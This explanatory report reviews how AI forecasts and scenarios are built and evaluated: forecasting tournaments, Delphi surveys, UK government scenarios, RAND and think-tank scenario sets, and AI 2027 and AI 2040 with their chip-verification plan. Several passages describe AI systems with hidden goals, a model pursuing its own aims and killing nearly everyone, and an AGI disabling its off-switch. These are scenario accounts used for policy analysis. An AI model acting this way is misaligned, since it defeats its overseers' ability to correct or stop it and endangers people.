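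Critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Panelists had no option for progress that fell short of the slow scenario, yet one critic put the chance of AI achieving even that much by 2030 at well under one in a thousand. Others thought it had already done so by 2025. The slow scenario's software abilities look modest now, since Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours by early 2026, but its household robots do not. When a scenario bundles many abilities, people can agree about each ability and still disagree about which scenario has come true.

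### How good the forecasts have been

The 169 participants in the 2022 tournament were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The tournament had 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across that result and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

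One surprise to which the forecasters gave a 2.3% chance could be bad luck, but four in the same direction look more like a systematic error. The four are not independent tests, though, because they all depended on the same general progress in language models. The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

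Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's. There was some evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Extending the current trend is therefore a reasonable option for a researcher who can't afford a panel.

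The institute found no relationship between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their views about long-term danger. Those who had been right about benchmarks were no more or less worried about extinction than those who had been wrong. The panel's figures for 2100 therefore have no track record to support them.

In a second test, covering a single year, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened. The 421 forecasters had volunteered through social media and a newsletter. Most had a little experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

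| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research problems in machine learning (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
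| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These enthusiasts did well on benchmarks, where they had trends to extend, but worse on what governments care about most. They underestimated revenue by a factor of nearly two, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI calculated that even with the right starting figure and the fastest growth that many of them assumed, their forecast would have been only $19.2 billion. They gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. They also expected public concern to rise much more than it did. People who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate than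 people who expected them later.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is younger, but some of its forecasts have already proved too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only about 15 problems, so the model solved five. Luck on a few problems could explain part of the jump, but it is unlikely to explain reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

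In Wave 8, the panel forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

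### A forecast about a famous problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven mathematical problems, the Millennium Prize problems, in 2000 and offers a prize for solving each. Only one had been solved by 2025. In August and September of that year, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve one. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

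For 2030, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 50% or more, and a quarter put it at 10% or less. The optimists cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that a solution might be a year or a year and a half away. One skeptic quoted the president of the Clay institute, who said, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious". Some thought that such problems needed a kind of creativity that language models could not have.

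OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after the survey closed. The optimists were right about the mathematics, and the median forecast was much too low.

The pessimists may still be right on the question as the panel asked it. The Clay institute accepts a solution only if a suitable outlet has published it, mathematicians generally accept it, and at least two years have passed since publication. A solution from September 2026 therefore cannot qualify before September 2028, and the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he read these rules and gave 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the median, largely because he took Hassabis seriously. For the only earlier solution to a Millennium problem, the prize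 came more than seven years later, so even 2030 is uncertain.

Mayland's 2% was an excellent forecast, but a minister who took it as the chance that AI would soon do mathematics of this kind would have been badly misinformed. Forecasters need precise conditions to settle who was right. Readers need to know those conditions too, and in this case the conditions obscured what most readers wanted to know.

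Based on this record, policymakers have reason to plan for capabilities that arrive earlier than the median forecast date. They have no similar reason to adjust forecasts of social effects in one direction, because forecasters have erred in both. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share of the panel's experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%.

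### Asking what should be done

Researchers often use a Delphi survey to gather recommendations. In the traditional form, experts answer a questionnaire separately. The organisers then circulate the answers and reasons without names, and the experts may revise their answers. After a few rounds, the organisers report where the group agrees and disagrees. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior researcher's good argument counts for as much as a minister's, and nobody loses face by changing their mind. Anonymity can't prevent people from drifting towards a view simply because most of the group holds it.

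The Millennium Project ran the best-known Delphi survey on AGI. It first put 22 questions to 55 leading figures from the United States, China, Russia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union, then drew on their answers for a larger survey at the end of 2023. The project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* reports that 335 futurists, diplomats and AGI experts from 65 countries assessed 40 possible rules and five models of global governance. The larger survey was a "real-time" Delphi, without rounds. For six weeks, participants could return to the online questionnaire as often as they liked to read comments and change their answers.

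The detailed results in The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) show that some 338 people signed in, but only about 229 answered anything. They left 2,109 ratings and comments, about nine each, on a questionnaire with 41 possible rules, so some of the percentages probably rest on far fewer than 229 people.

Participants rated each rule out of ten, and the report gives the share who chose 9 or 10. The highest and lowest were:

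| Possible rule | Share giving 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable its off-switch or another AGI's, or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| Unauthorised people or machines cannot operate or change an AGI | 73% |
| An AGI has a rich capacity for self-reflection and compassion | 29% |
| Software inside every AGI allows continuous auditing by governments | 29% |
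| A UN agency learns from the checks in the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | 28% |

A rating of 8 out of 10 counts the same as a rating of 1 here, so a low score does not mean that people objected. It is still odd that learning from existing treaties, which sounds easy and sensible, came last. Perhaps participants thought that those treaties had failed, or perhaps the idea seemed too obvious to deserve a 10. The executive summary recommends the three lowest-rated rules alongside the highest-rated ones, so someone who reads only the summary cannot tell which rules were rated low.

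The five global models received similar ratings. The most popular was a body of governments, companies, academics and civil society that would work with a set of narrow AI systems, and 51% expected it to be highly or very highly effective. The figure was 47% for a UN agency that shared its work with other international organisations, 45% for an AGI that emerges from many developers and belongs to nobody, 42% for putting the most powerful chips into a few internationally supervised centres, and 41% for a UN agency with separate divisions for AGI and for narrower AI.

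With about 229 respondents at most, a gap of a few percentage points means little. Leaving AGI to a decentralised network and locking the hardware away under international supervision are nearly opposite policies, yet almost equal numbers favoured each. The 51% is not an endorsement by the world's experts.

The comments are often more useful than the scores. For example, the rule that an AGI must have an off-switch was among the most popular, but participants warned that switching off a system that other services depend on could do damage, and that an attacker might use the switch. One suggested switching off parts of the system separately. Others noted that a log of everything users do would threaten privacy, and that nobody knows what would count as proof that an AGI shares human values. A government writing such a rule would have to solve these problems, and the 75% figure doesn't show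 how.

### What agreement among experts is worth

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) found even stronger agreement about what AI companies should do. They invited 92 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society to take a survey, and 51 replied. On average, the respondents agreed with all 50 proposed practices. About 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders audit it, restrict how people use it and hire testers to attack it.

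The survey was useful three and a half years ago because it gave regulators a list of measures that people inside and outside the companies were willing to support. But such broad agreement also raises the question of whose views the survey left out.

The choice of whom to invite is a bigger problem than the people who did not reply. If about 50 of the 51 respondents supported outside audits and all 41 people who did not reply opposed them, a slim majority of the 92 would still have been in favour. But a list of leading experts on AGI safety and governance consists largely of people who already think that AGI is possible and needs governing. It is much less likely to include engineers who regard the idea as a distraction, or founders of small companies who would have to pay for the audits.

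The Millennium Project recruited participants through its own national branches and contacts, and its questions assumed a good deal. Participants rated what a UN agency should do, although some doubted in their comments that such an agency could enforce anything. The survey also defined AGI as a system that can edit its own code and act autonomously. People who have just read that definition will probably want an off-switch, while people picturing software that does office work very well might put liability law first.

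Researchers can reduce these biases as Grace and colleagues did, by sampling from a defined population and checking who did not respond. They can also report each group's answers separately. If safety researchers, company lawyers and trade unionists all support outside audits, that is much stronger evidence than the same level of support from one community.

Even in a perfect sample, respondents can agree with every statement without making trade-offs. They can give ten out of ten to inspections, audits, licences and logs without asking who will do the work. A ministry would learn more if it gave them a fixed budget and made them choose five of the 41 rules.

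## Building a set of contrasting scenarios and testing a policy against them

A government that surveys experts gets a range of dates and a list of recommendations, but it still doesn't know whether a particular policy would work if the typical forecast were wrong. Planners therefore write scenarios, which are coherent accounts of different possible futures, and check how the policy would do in each. The British Government Office for Science has done this for AI twice and has explained its method in detail.

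### From 32 combinations to five futures

The office built its first set quickly in 2023, for an international summit on AI safety that November. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes how staff worked with more than 70 experts. They first looked for critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and are very hard to predict. They made important factors that seemed fairly predictable, such as further improvement in the leading models over the next few years, part of the background of every scenario.

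This produced 27 uncertainties, which the staff grouped into five: what AI can do, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each of the five, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, giving $2^5 = 32$ combinations.

Some of those combinations make little sense. To find them, the office used morphological analysis, which checks whether each pair of outcomes could occur together. With five uncertainties there are 40 such pairs, and each appears in 8 of the 32 combinations. If the experts decide, for example, that AI that barely improves could not also become part of everyone's daily routine, that judgement removes a quarter of the set. The method saves a lot of work, but a single mistaken judgement can wrongly discard eight combinations.

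Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting, rather than the five they thought most likely.

### The 2026 revision

The Government Office for Science published its first set of scenarios in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026 with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which rates each uncertainty on a scale from 1 to 5. The new set has six uncertainties because it separates labour displacement from adoption, whereas the earlier set treated both as aspects of how much people use AI. A country could use AI in every office and lose few jobs if AI mostly helped workers, or many if it mostly replaced them.

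| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. Open Frontier differs in that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, come close to the best private ones, and criminals use them effectively. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a person working remotely can do. In Take-Off, it outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task, and the leading system has hidden goals that its developers never intended.

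Whether a high score is desirable depends on the scale. A 5 for security means that AI systems behave as intended, while a 5 for displacement means that they are replacing large numbers of workers. Each scale covers only the range the office considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for adoption means that many people use AI.

The scores in the table come from the headings of the scenario narratives. The written descriptions of the charts sometimes give different scores. One description puts Slow Burn at about 5 for security and just above 0 for displacement, although the scale starts at 1. An annex also gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of a 3.

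The table also shows which futures are missing. The only scenario with a 5 for capability has a 1 for security, so officials can't use the set to examine a world in which extremely capable AI is safe. No scenario combines capable AI with low adoption either, though the Government Office for Science accepts that this could happen if laws, restricted access or habits kept people from using it. A ministry that wants to examine one of these missing futures has to write its own scenario.

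### No probabilities and no British policy

The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is. It argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. Leaving them out also makes it harder for officials to dismiss an uncomfortable future before thinking about it.

The cost appears when somebody has to spend money. Suppose a plan to protect the electricity grid would save £10 billion in Take-Off and waste £1 billion in any other future. If the chance of Take-Off is $p$, the expected gain in billions of pounds is

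$$10p - 1(1 - p) = 11p - 1$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 1/11, or about 9%. An official who treats the five scenarios as equally likely, perhaps without noticing, gives Take-Off 20% and buys the plan. An official who thinks the chance is 2% does not. The scenarios can't say who is right, but they do reduce the disagreement to whether the chance is above 9%, which is a question for a forecasting panel. Planners can also compare policies by how much they would regret each one, which needs no probabilities.

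The office also leaves out anything the British government might do. If Transformation Economy included a retraining scheme, nobody could use the scenario to test the effect of adding one. But the office admitted in its first set of scenarios that a government is unlikely to do nothing until 2030, calling this implausible. Ministers who saw unemployment reach recession levels in 2029 would surely act, so the darker scenarios probably overstate how bad things would get.

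The rule is also hard to follow consistently. In Augmented Growth, the European Union and the countries of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance, which includes Britain, have agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain has presumably signed, so the scenario is a poor baseline for testing whether Britain should join such an agreement.

### Putting a retraining grant through four futures

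The office advises officials to stress-test a policy by asking which features of each scenario would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they would need to change today. Suppose a minister proposes a £10,000 grant for any office worker who loses a job to AI, to pay for a course lasting up to a year. The minister will call it a success if most recipients then find steady work at close to their old pay.

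Few people would qualify in Slow Burn, because companies mostly cut junior posts or hire fewer people, and graduates who were never hired have not lost a job. Some workers in software, customer service and accountancy do lose their jobs, and many of them accept much lower pay elsewhere. AI creates only a few new jobs, such as auditing AI systems, so the grant would fail if it trained thousands of people for them. The timing could also be bad, because AI companies' share prices fall sharply in 2028 and British businesses cut their investment.

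The minister's grant has its best chance of succeeding in the Augmented Growth scenario. Unemployment is stable, AI creates many new roles, and rising pay among office workers increases demand in hospitality and construction. Most people keep their jobs, but their work changes from doing tasks to directing teams of AI agents. The grant would still fail, because an accountant in that position needs training while employed and the grant pays only after dismissal.

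In Transformation Economy, AI has almost the same abilities as in Augmented Growth, but companies mainly use it to replace people. The change is sudden, and only half of those replaced find new work. The grant then fails because there are too few jobs, and an evaluation could easily miss this. For example, 1,000 office workers might lose their jobs when there are only 500 vacancies they could fill. If the government trains 200 of them and 160 of those find work, the other 800 compete for the remaining 340 jobs. An evaluator would find that 80% of the trained group had work, compared with 42.5% of the others, and might conclude that the grant had worked, even though 500 people would have found jobs without it.

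Training would raise total employment if some jobs were vacant because nobody had the right skills. But the shortages in the Transformation Economy scenario are of experienced professionals, and a one-year course can't give trainees that experience. Revenue from taxes on wages also falls in this scenario while welfare spending rises, so the treasury would be tempted to cut the grant just as claims peaked.

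Money is less of a problem in Take-Off if the government can tax the owners of capital, because the economy grows as fast as it did in the boom after the Second World War. Here too, only half of the workers replaced find new jobs. Most of the new jobs need skilled hands, physical presence or human contact, or are legally reserved for people. But robots can already handle complex tasks in many industries, so someone who retrains for factory work in 2029 may soon lose that job as well. In the take-off scenario from *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, governments launch retraining programmes and then realise that AI might be able to do many of the new jobs within a year. Retraining is a poor investment if the new job disappears before the course has paid for itself.

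The test suggests several changes to the grant. The minister could open it to people who are still employed and to graduates who have never been hired, and review the list of eligible courses every year. The minister could also decide in advance when to stop relying on training. For example, if fewer than 60% of all displaced office workers found a job within a year, the government would move money from courses to income support. The figure has to cover all displaced workers, because grant recipients alone can have a high success rate even when there are too few jobs. This figure is also a better warning sign than any measure of AI capability, since AI is equally capable in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios.

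Britain's Department of Health and Social Care has run a larger exercise of this kind. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable, used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, and then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about the results. This saved effort, but a plan that depends on capable AI could succeed in all three scenarios and still fail in Slow Burn, where public opposition discourages some uses of AI in healthcare.

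### Two other ways to divide up the future

The Centre for Future Generations presents five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, on two axes. One is speed, meaning whether progress levels off or becomes rapid because AI does AI research. The other is concentration, meaning whether one organisation dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings.

In Plateau, for example, the leading company bets on one very large training run in 2027. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors pull out, and cheap, useful AI gradually spreads. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model that anyone can download, and hackers remove the safeguards and use it to attack small firms and local governments. Officials can use paired endings like these to test a cybersecurity budget because they can see which event separates the two futures.

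The two axes make the set easy to remember, but the method was more complicated. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors, kept nine, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. This gave 512 combinations of answers, which its staff filtered by looking at pairs and groups of three, then sorted into about ten types. They left job losses out of the nine because they saw them mainly as a result of other factors, so a labour ministry will find the British set more useful.

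The staff filtered the scenarios partly by what they wanted policymakers to think about. They left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse seemed more relevant to policy. Because of this selection, the stories are not evidence that powerful open models lead to disaster.

RAND, an American research organisation, was more interested in which countries would gain power. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, combined two patterns of development with four outcomes:

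| Outcome | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

They tested and revised the scenarios through 26 interviews, and chose futures for their impact rather than their probability. The table lists the assumptions behind each outcome. For example, the coalition of democracies succeeds only if American companies stay ahead, businesses adopt AGI quickly, people can control it, and allies help to keep advanced chips from rivals. If the allies stop cooperating, American officials know that this future is becoming less likely. The table cannot show whether a single leader would be good for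 the United States, because the outcome is part of each scenario's design.

Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their two axes are not independent, since governments can also change how concentrated development is. They also mention a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power over everyone else. This outcome may matter most to Britain, India or Brazil, but they cover it only within the first two rows.

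### How scenario sets go wrong

Scenarios with dates can become outdated quickly. In the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, shortages of data and money have stopped companies from training ever-larger models by late 2026. In reality, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, and progress in predicting code sped up. Scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research, were an earlier sign that progress was faster than in Plateau. The centre started from a score of 0.75 in 2024, assumed that gradual progress would add steps of about 0.05 to 0.1, and put the 2025 score in its Take-off scenario at 1.21. The actual score was 1.13, much closer to Take-off, although Epoch AI's starting figure was lower than the centre's, so the scores may not be fully comparable. Progress could still level off, but later than in Plateau.

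The range between extremes can also be too narrow. In the British set of 2023, the lowest outcome for capability in 2030 was AI limited to "call and response" under human supervision. By 2026 the same office was describing AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little human help. A workshop in Ottawa in March 2025 used a wider range, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe in *AI National Security Scenarios*. It runs from a stall, in which AI in 2030 is barely better than today's, to AI more capable than all of humanity combined. They think a stall is unlikely and included it to mark the edge of the range. The revised British set has no stall scenario, because even the lowest capability score, 1, means AI substantially better than that of 2026.

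That lowest level already looks too low in some fields, though this comparison is the author's, not the office's. At level 1, AI in 2030 can complete software tasks that would take an experienced person days. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on tasks with checkable answers, but with a success rate of only 50%. AI at level 1 also supports scientists but remains "limited at producing novel insights" and can't drive breakthroughs by itself. The Navier–Stokes solution came three months after the office published that description, so in mathematics AI has passed the lowest level for 2030 about four years early.

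Level 1 still fairly describes AI in work that is harder to check, such as designing evaluations, where it struggles with open-ended tasks and needs people to step in. Slow Burn therefore remains a reasonable test for the retraining grant, because unreliable AI, legal liability and public opposition protect most jobs in that scenario. A science ministry would need to revise the scenario before using it.

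The most common mistake is to read scenarios as predictions. Some detailed stories, such as AI 2027, are meant as forecasts, but the British ones are not. The office's figure of half of displaced workers finding no new job is an assumption, not a forecast. It appears in almost the same words in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, although economic growth is weak in one and rapid in the other. Every future in the 2023 set was difficult because the office deliberately left out benign ones, so the set is not evidence that AI will probably go badly.

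The office makes the mistake more likely by presenting "key findings" that read like forecasts. One is that the market for the most advanced AI is "expected to remain highly concentrated toward 2030". An official who plans around that finding rules out Open Frontier, one of the five scenarios, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier.

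## Writing one detailed forecast and a plan to go with it

The British planners wrote several futures and committed to none of them. *AI 2027*, from April 2025, instead tells one story, with dates, that is specific enough to turn out wrong. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote it with three co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI. US Vice President JD Vance read the story, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

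In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team wrote the scenario because many people had warned that AI might take over, but few had worked out what that would look like month by month. The team extended existing trends, interviewed experts, ran wargames and drew on Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. They then wrote the story forwards, repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next.

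### The story and its two endings

In mid-2025, AI agents can order a takeaway but often get the order wrong. Later that year, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains a model that is especially good at helping with AI research. Coding becomes largely automated in early 2026. In mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives them far more computing power, and in early 2027, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models.

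By March 2027 OpenBrain has a model that codes better than any human. AI then does more and more of the work of improving AI, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year. In October 2027 the public learns that OpenBrain's newest model is probably pursuing aims of its own, and a small committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

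In one ending, the committee carries on because China is close behind, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and builds a system that people can control, but this leaves the committee in charge of the most powerful technology in history. The authors later summarised the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

### The models behind the dates

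The date for the superhuman coder came partly from a model that extrapolated the growth of time horizons. Critics doubted the shape of its curve. Under exponential growth, each doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of time. The model also gave weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

An example with illustrative figures shows how much this matters. From one hour in March 2025, 11 doublings would bring the time horizon to 2,048 hours, roughly a working year. At five months each, they take 55 months and end in October 2029. If the first takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they take

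$$5 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^{11}}{1 - 0.9} \approx 34 \text{ months}$$

and end in January 2028. On this second curve, even infinitely many doublings take only 50 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in May 2029, before the steady curve has reached one working year, and it would do so on the same date if it had started at one minute. Most of the forecast comes from the choice of curve, and a few years of data can't settle which curve is right.

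In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2027*, one of its authors replied that the team had formed its views before METR published its trend, and that newer models were already above the exponential line. The first point is fair, but it means the model was not the main reason for the dates. Forecasters who worked on the model also disagreed about the dates. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the AI Futures forecasters expected. Lifland's own median was 2030, while the model's output was December 2028.

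The story's dates were earlier than the authors' median forecasts from the beginning. When newspapers reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for AI doom, the team replied that it had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*. That is true, but a title with a year in it was always likely to make readers think the team was confident in that date.

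In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows which horizon, if any, would amount to full automation of coding. It now prefers to forecast from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The target is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. This gives

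$$5 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{20 - 1}{2 - 1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

or about May 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range that METR measured in a study it considered biased downwards, the answer would be May 2029. An uncertain input now moves the date by a year, which is much better than before.

Forecasts based on revenue and on time horizons gave similar dates, which the team found encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published another update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

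### How the forecast has done

The team has graded itself twice, in February and August 2026. These are some of the claims that anyone can check:

| Claim | In the story or its model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
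| Lead over other American companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China's lag behind the best American models, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 7 months |
| China merges its AI projects | mid-2026 | no sign by August 2026 |
| Leading company secure against major criminal gangs and insiders | mid-2026 | not by August 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | about 3 working weeks | up to 27 hours in November 2026, at only 50% success |

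AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the measurable claims ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The team averaged by category because seven of the 15 claims concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and would otherwise have dominated the result. A plain average gives 75%. The team also found a mistake in its originally published time-horizon graph. Progress ran at 66% of the pace in that graph but at 104% of the pace in a corrected one.

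In August the team raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the improvement comes from a change of method, because the team had by then dropped some older claims, including its forecast of mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of its clearest misses.

Outsiders have reached fairly similar conclusions. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, found that everything predicted for August had happened by the end of September. Being one month late on a forecast made about five months ahead is a pace of roughly 83%, though the post notes that these were the easiest claims to verify. The blog Second Thoughts questioned what the 65% measures, since one component, AI's effect on the speed of research, had scored only 17%. An author replied that the score was low mostly because the team had since lowered its estimate of how useful AI was when the story began.

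The grades for descriptive claims deserve more suspicion, because it is easier to agree that coding agents "function more like employees" than that a score reached 85%. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that the model OpenBrain trains in late 2025 should, by the team's own graph, have a time horizon of between a week and a month at 80% success. No such model existed, yet the team graded the passages about it as mostly correct.

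Overall, the record is good for a forecast this detailed. But the scenario was most accurate about trends already under way, and its main political prediction for 2026, about China, failed. These results don't test its most important prediction, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence within a year.

### A recommendation written as a story

In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and four colleagues published the AI Futures Project's sequel, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". It is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but after recommending a set of policies, they try to predict honestly what would follow from them. They argue that most AI policies look worse once somebody has to write a plausible story in which those policies succeed, and that they should test their own policies this way first.

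In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that prevents superintelligence from arriving in 2030. The world stops training new models while negotiators work out the details. When training resumes, companies have to publish their research methods, so dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. The companies do not publish their trained models, because a secret project could use them and users could strip out their safeguards. Governments raise a shared limit on AI capability step by step until, in the mid-2030s, AI is about as able as the best human experts. Governments then hold it there for years while these systems work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend. Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

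The authors also considered a long, complete pause, which they call Plan S. They take it seriously but think it would plausibly collapse within about a decade and restart the race. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes them as saying that the choice depends on how stable a deal would be and on whether more capable AI helps with safety. Someone who thinks a treaty could last 50 years should prefer the pause.

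### How the verification is meant to work

The deal has to hold between governments that expect each other to cheat. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write both stories, explains the scheme in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They locate the existing chips, most of which sit in data centres too large to hide, and trace the rest through sales records. Then they move the chips to licensed sites that the other side's auditors can inspect. Alexander and his co-authors estimate that this would account for 98.5% of all chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That is one reason they don't want the deal to last too long.

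During the pause, companies may run existing models but not train new ones, so auditors also need to know which of the two the chips are doing. Training requires racks of chips to constantly exchange enormous updates, while answering users takes little traffic between racks. Inspectors could therefore remove the fast network between racks and cap the slower one. With a cap of 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter.

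Inspectors could also record the traffic and rerun a random sample of computations, to check that each answer came from an approved model. They would not need many. If they rerun one computation in 1,000 and a company runs 5,000 forbidden ones, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%$$

The weak points are practical. Some training methods need far less communication, and nobody knows how well they would work across thousands of racks. Wiping each rack's memory regularly would stop a company from secretly building a new model there, but an early test apparently took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Inspectors who rerun computations on their own machines may also learn users' private data. Alexander thinks the technology would take one to two years to prepare, so work on it would have to start well before 2029.

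### If the deal breaks down

The plan includes a response in case the deal fails. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country's centres are within easy reach of the other's forces. If the deal ends, each country moves to seize the other's centres, and each destroys its own before they can be taken. In the plan, this is called "mutually assured compute destruction", and it is meant to return everyone to a slower pace.

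If the deal collapses and the data centres survive, the danger could be greater than if nobody had made a deal, because an intelligence explosion would run faster. Tom Davidson calculates how much faster in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under the plan, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The calculation uses an estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so it would run $5^2 = 25$ times faster in 2033 and $5^4 = 625$ times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040, perhaps less time than it takes to detect the cheating.

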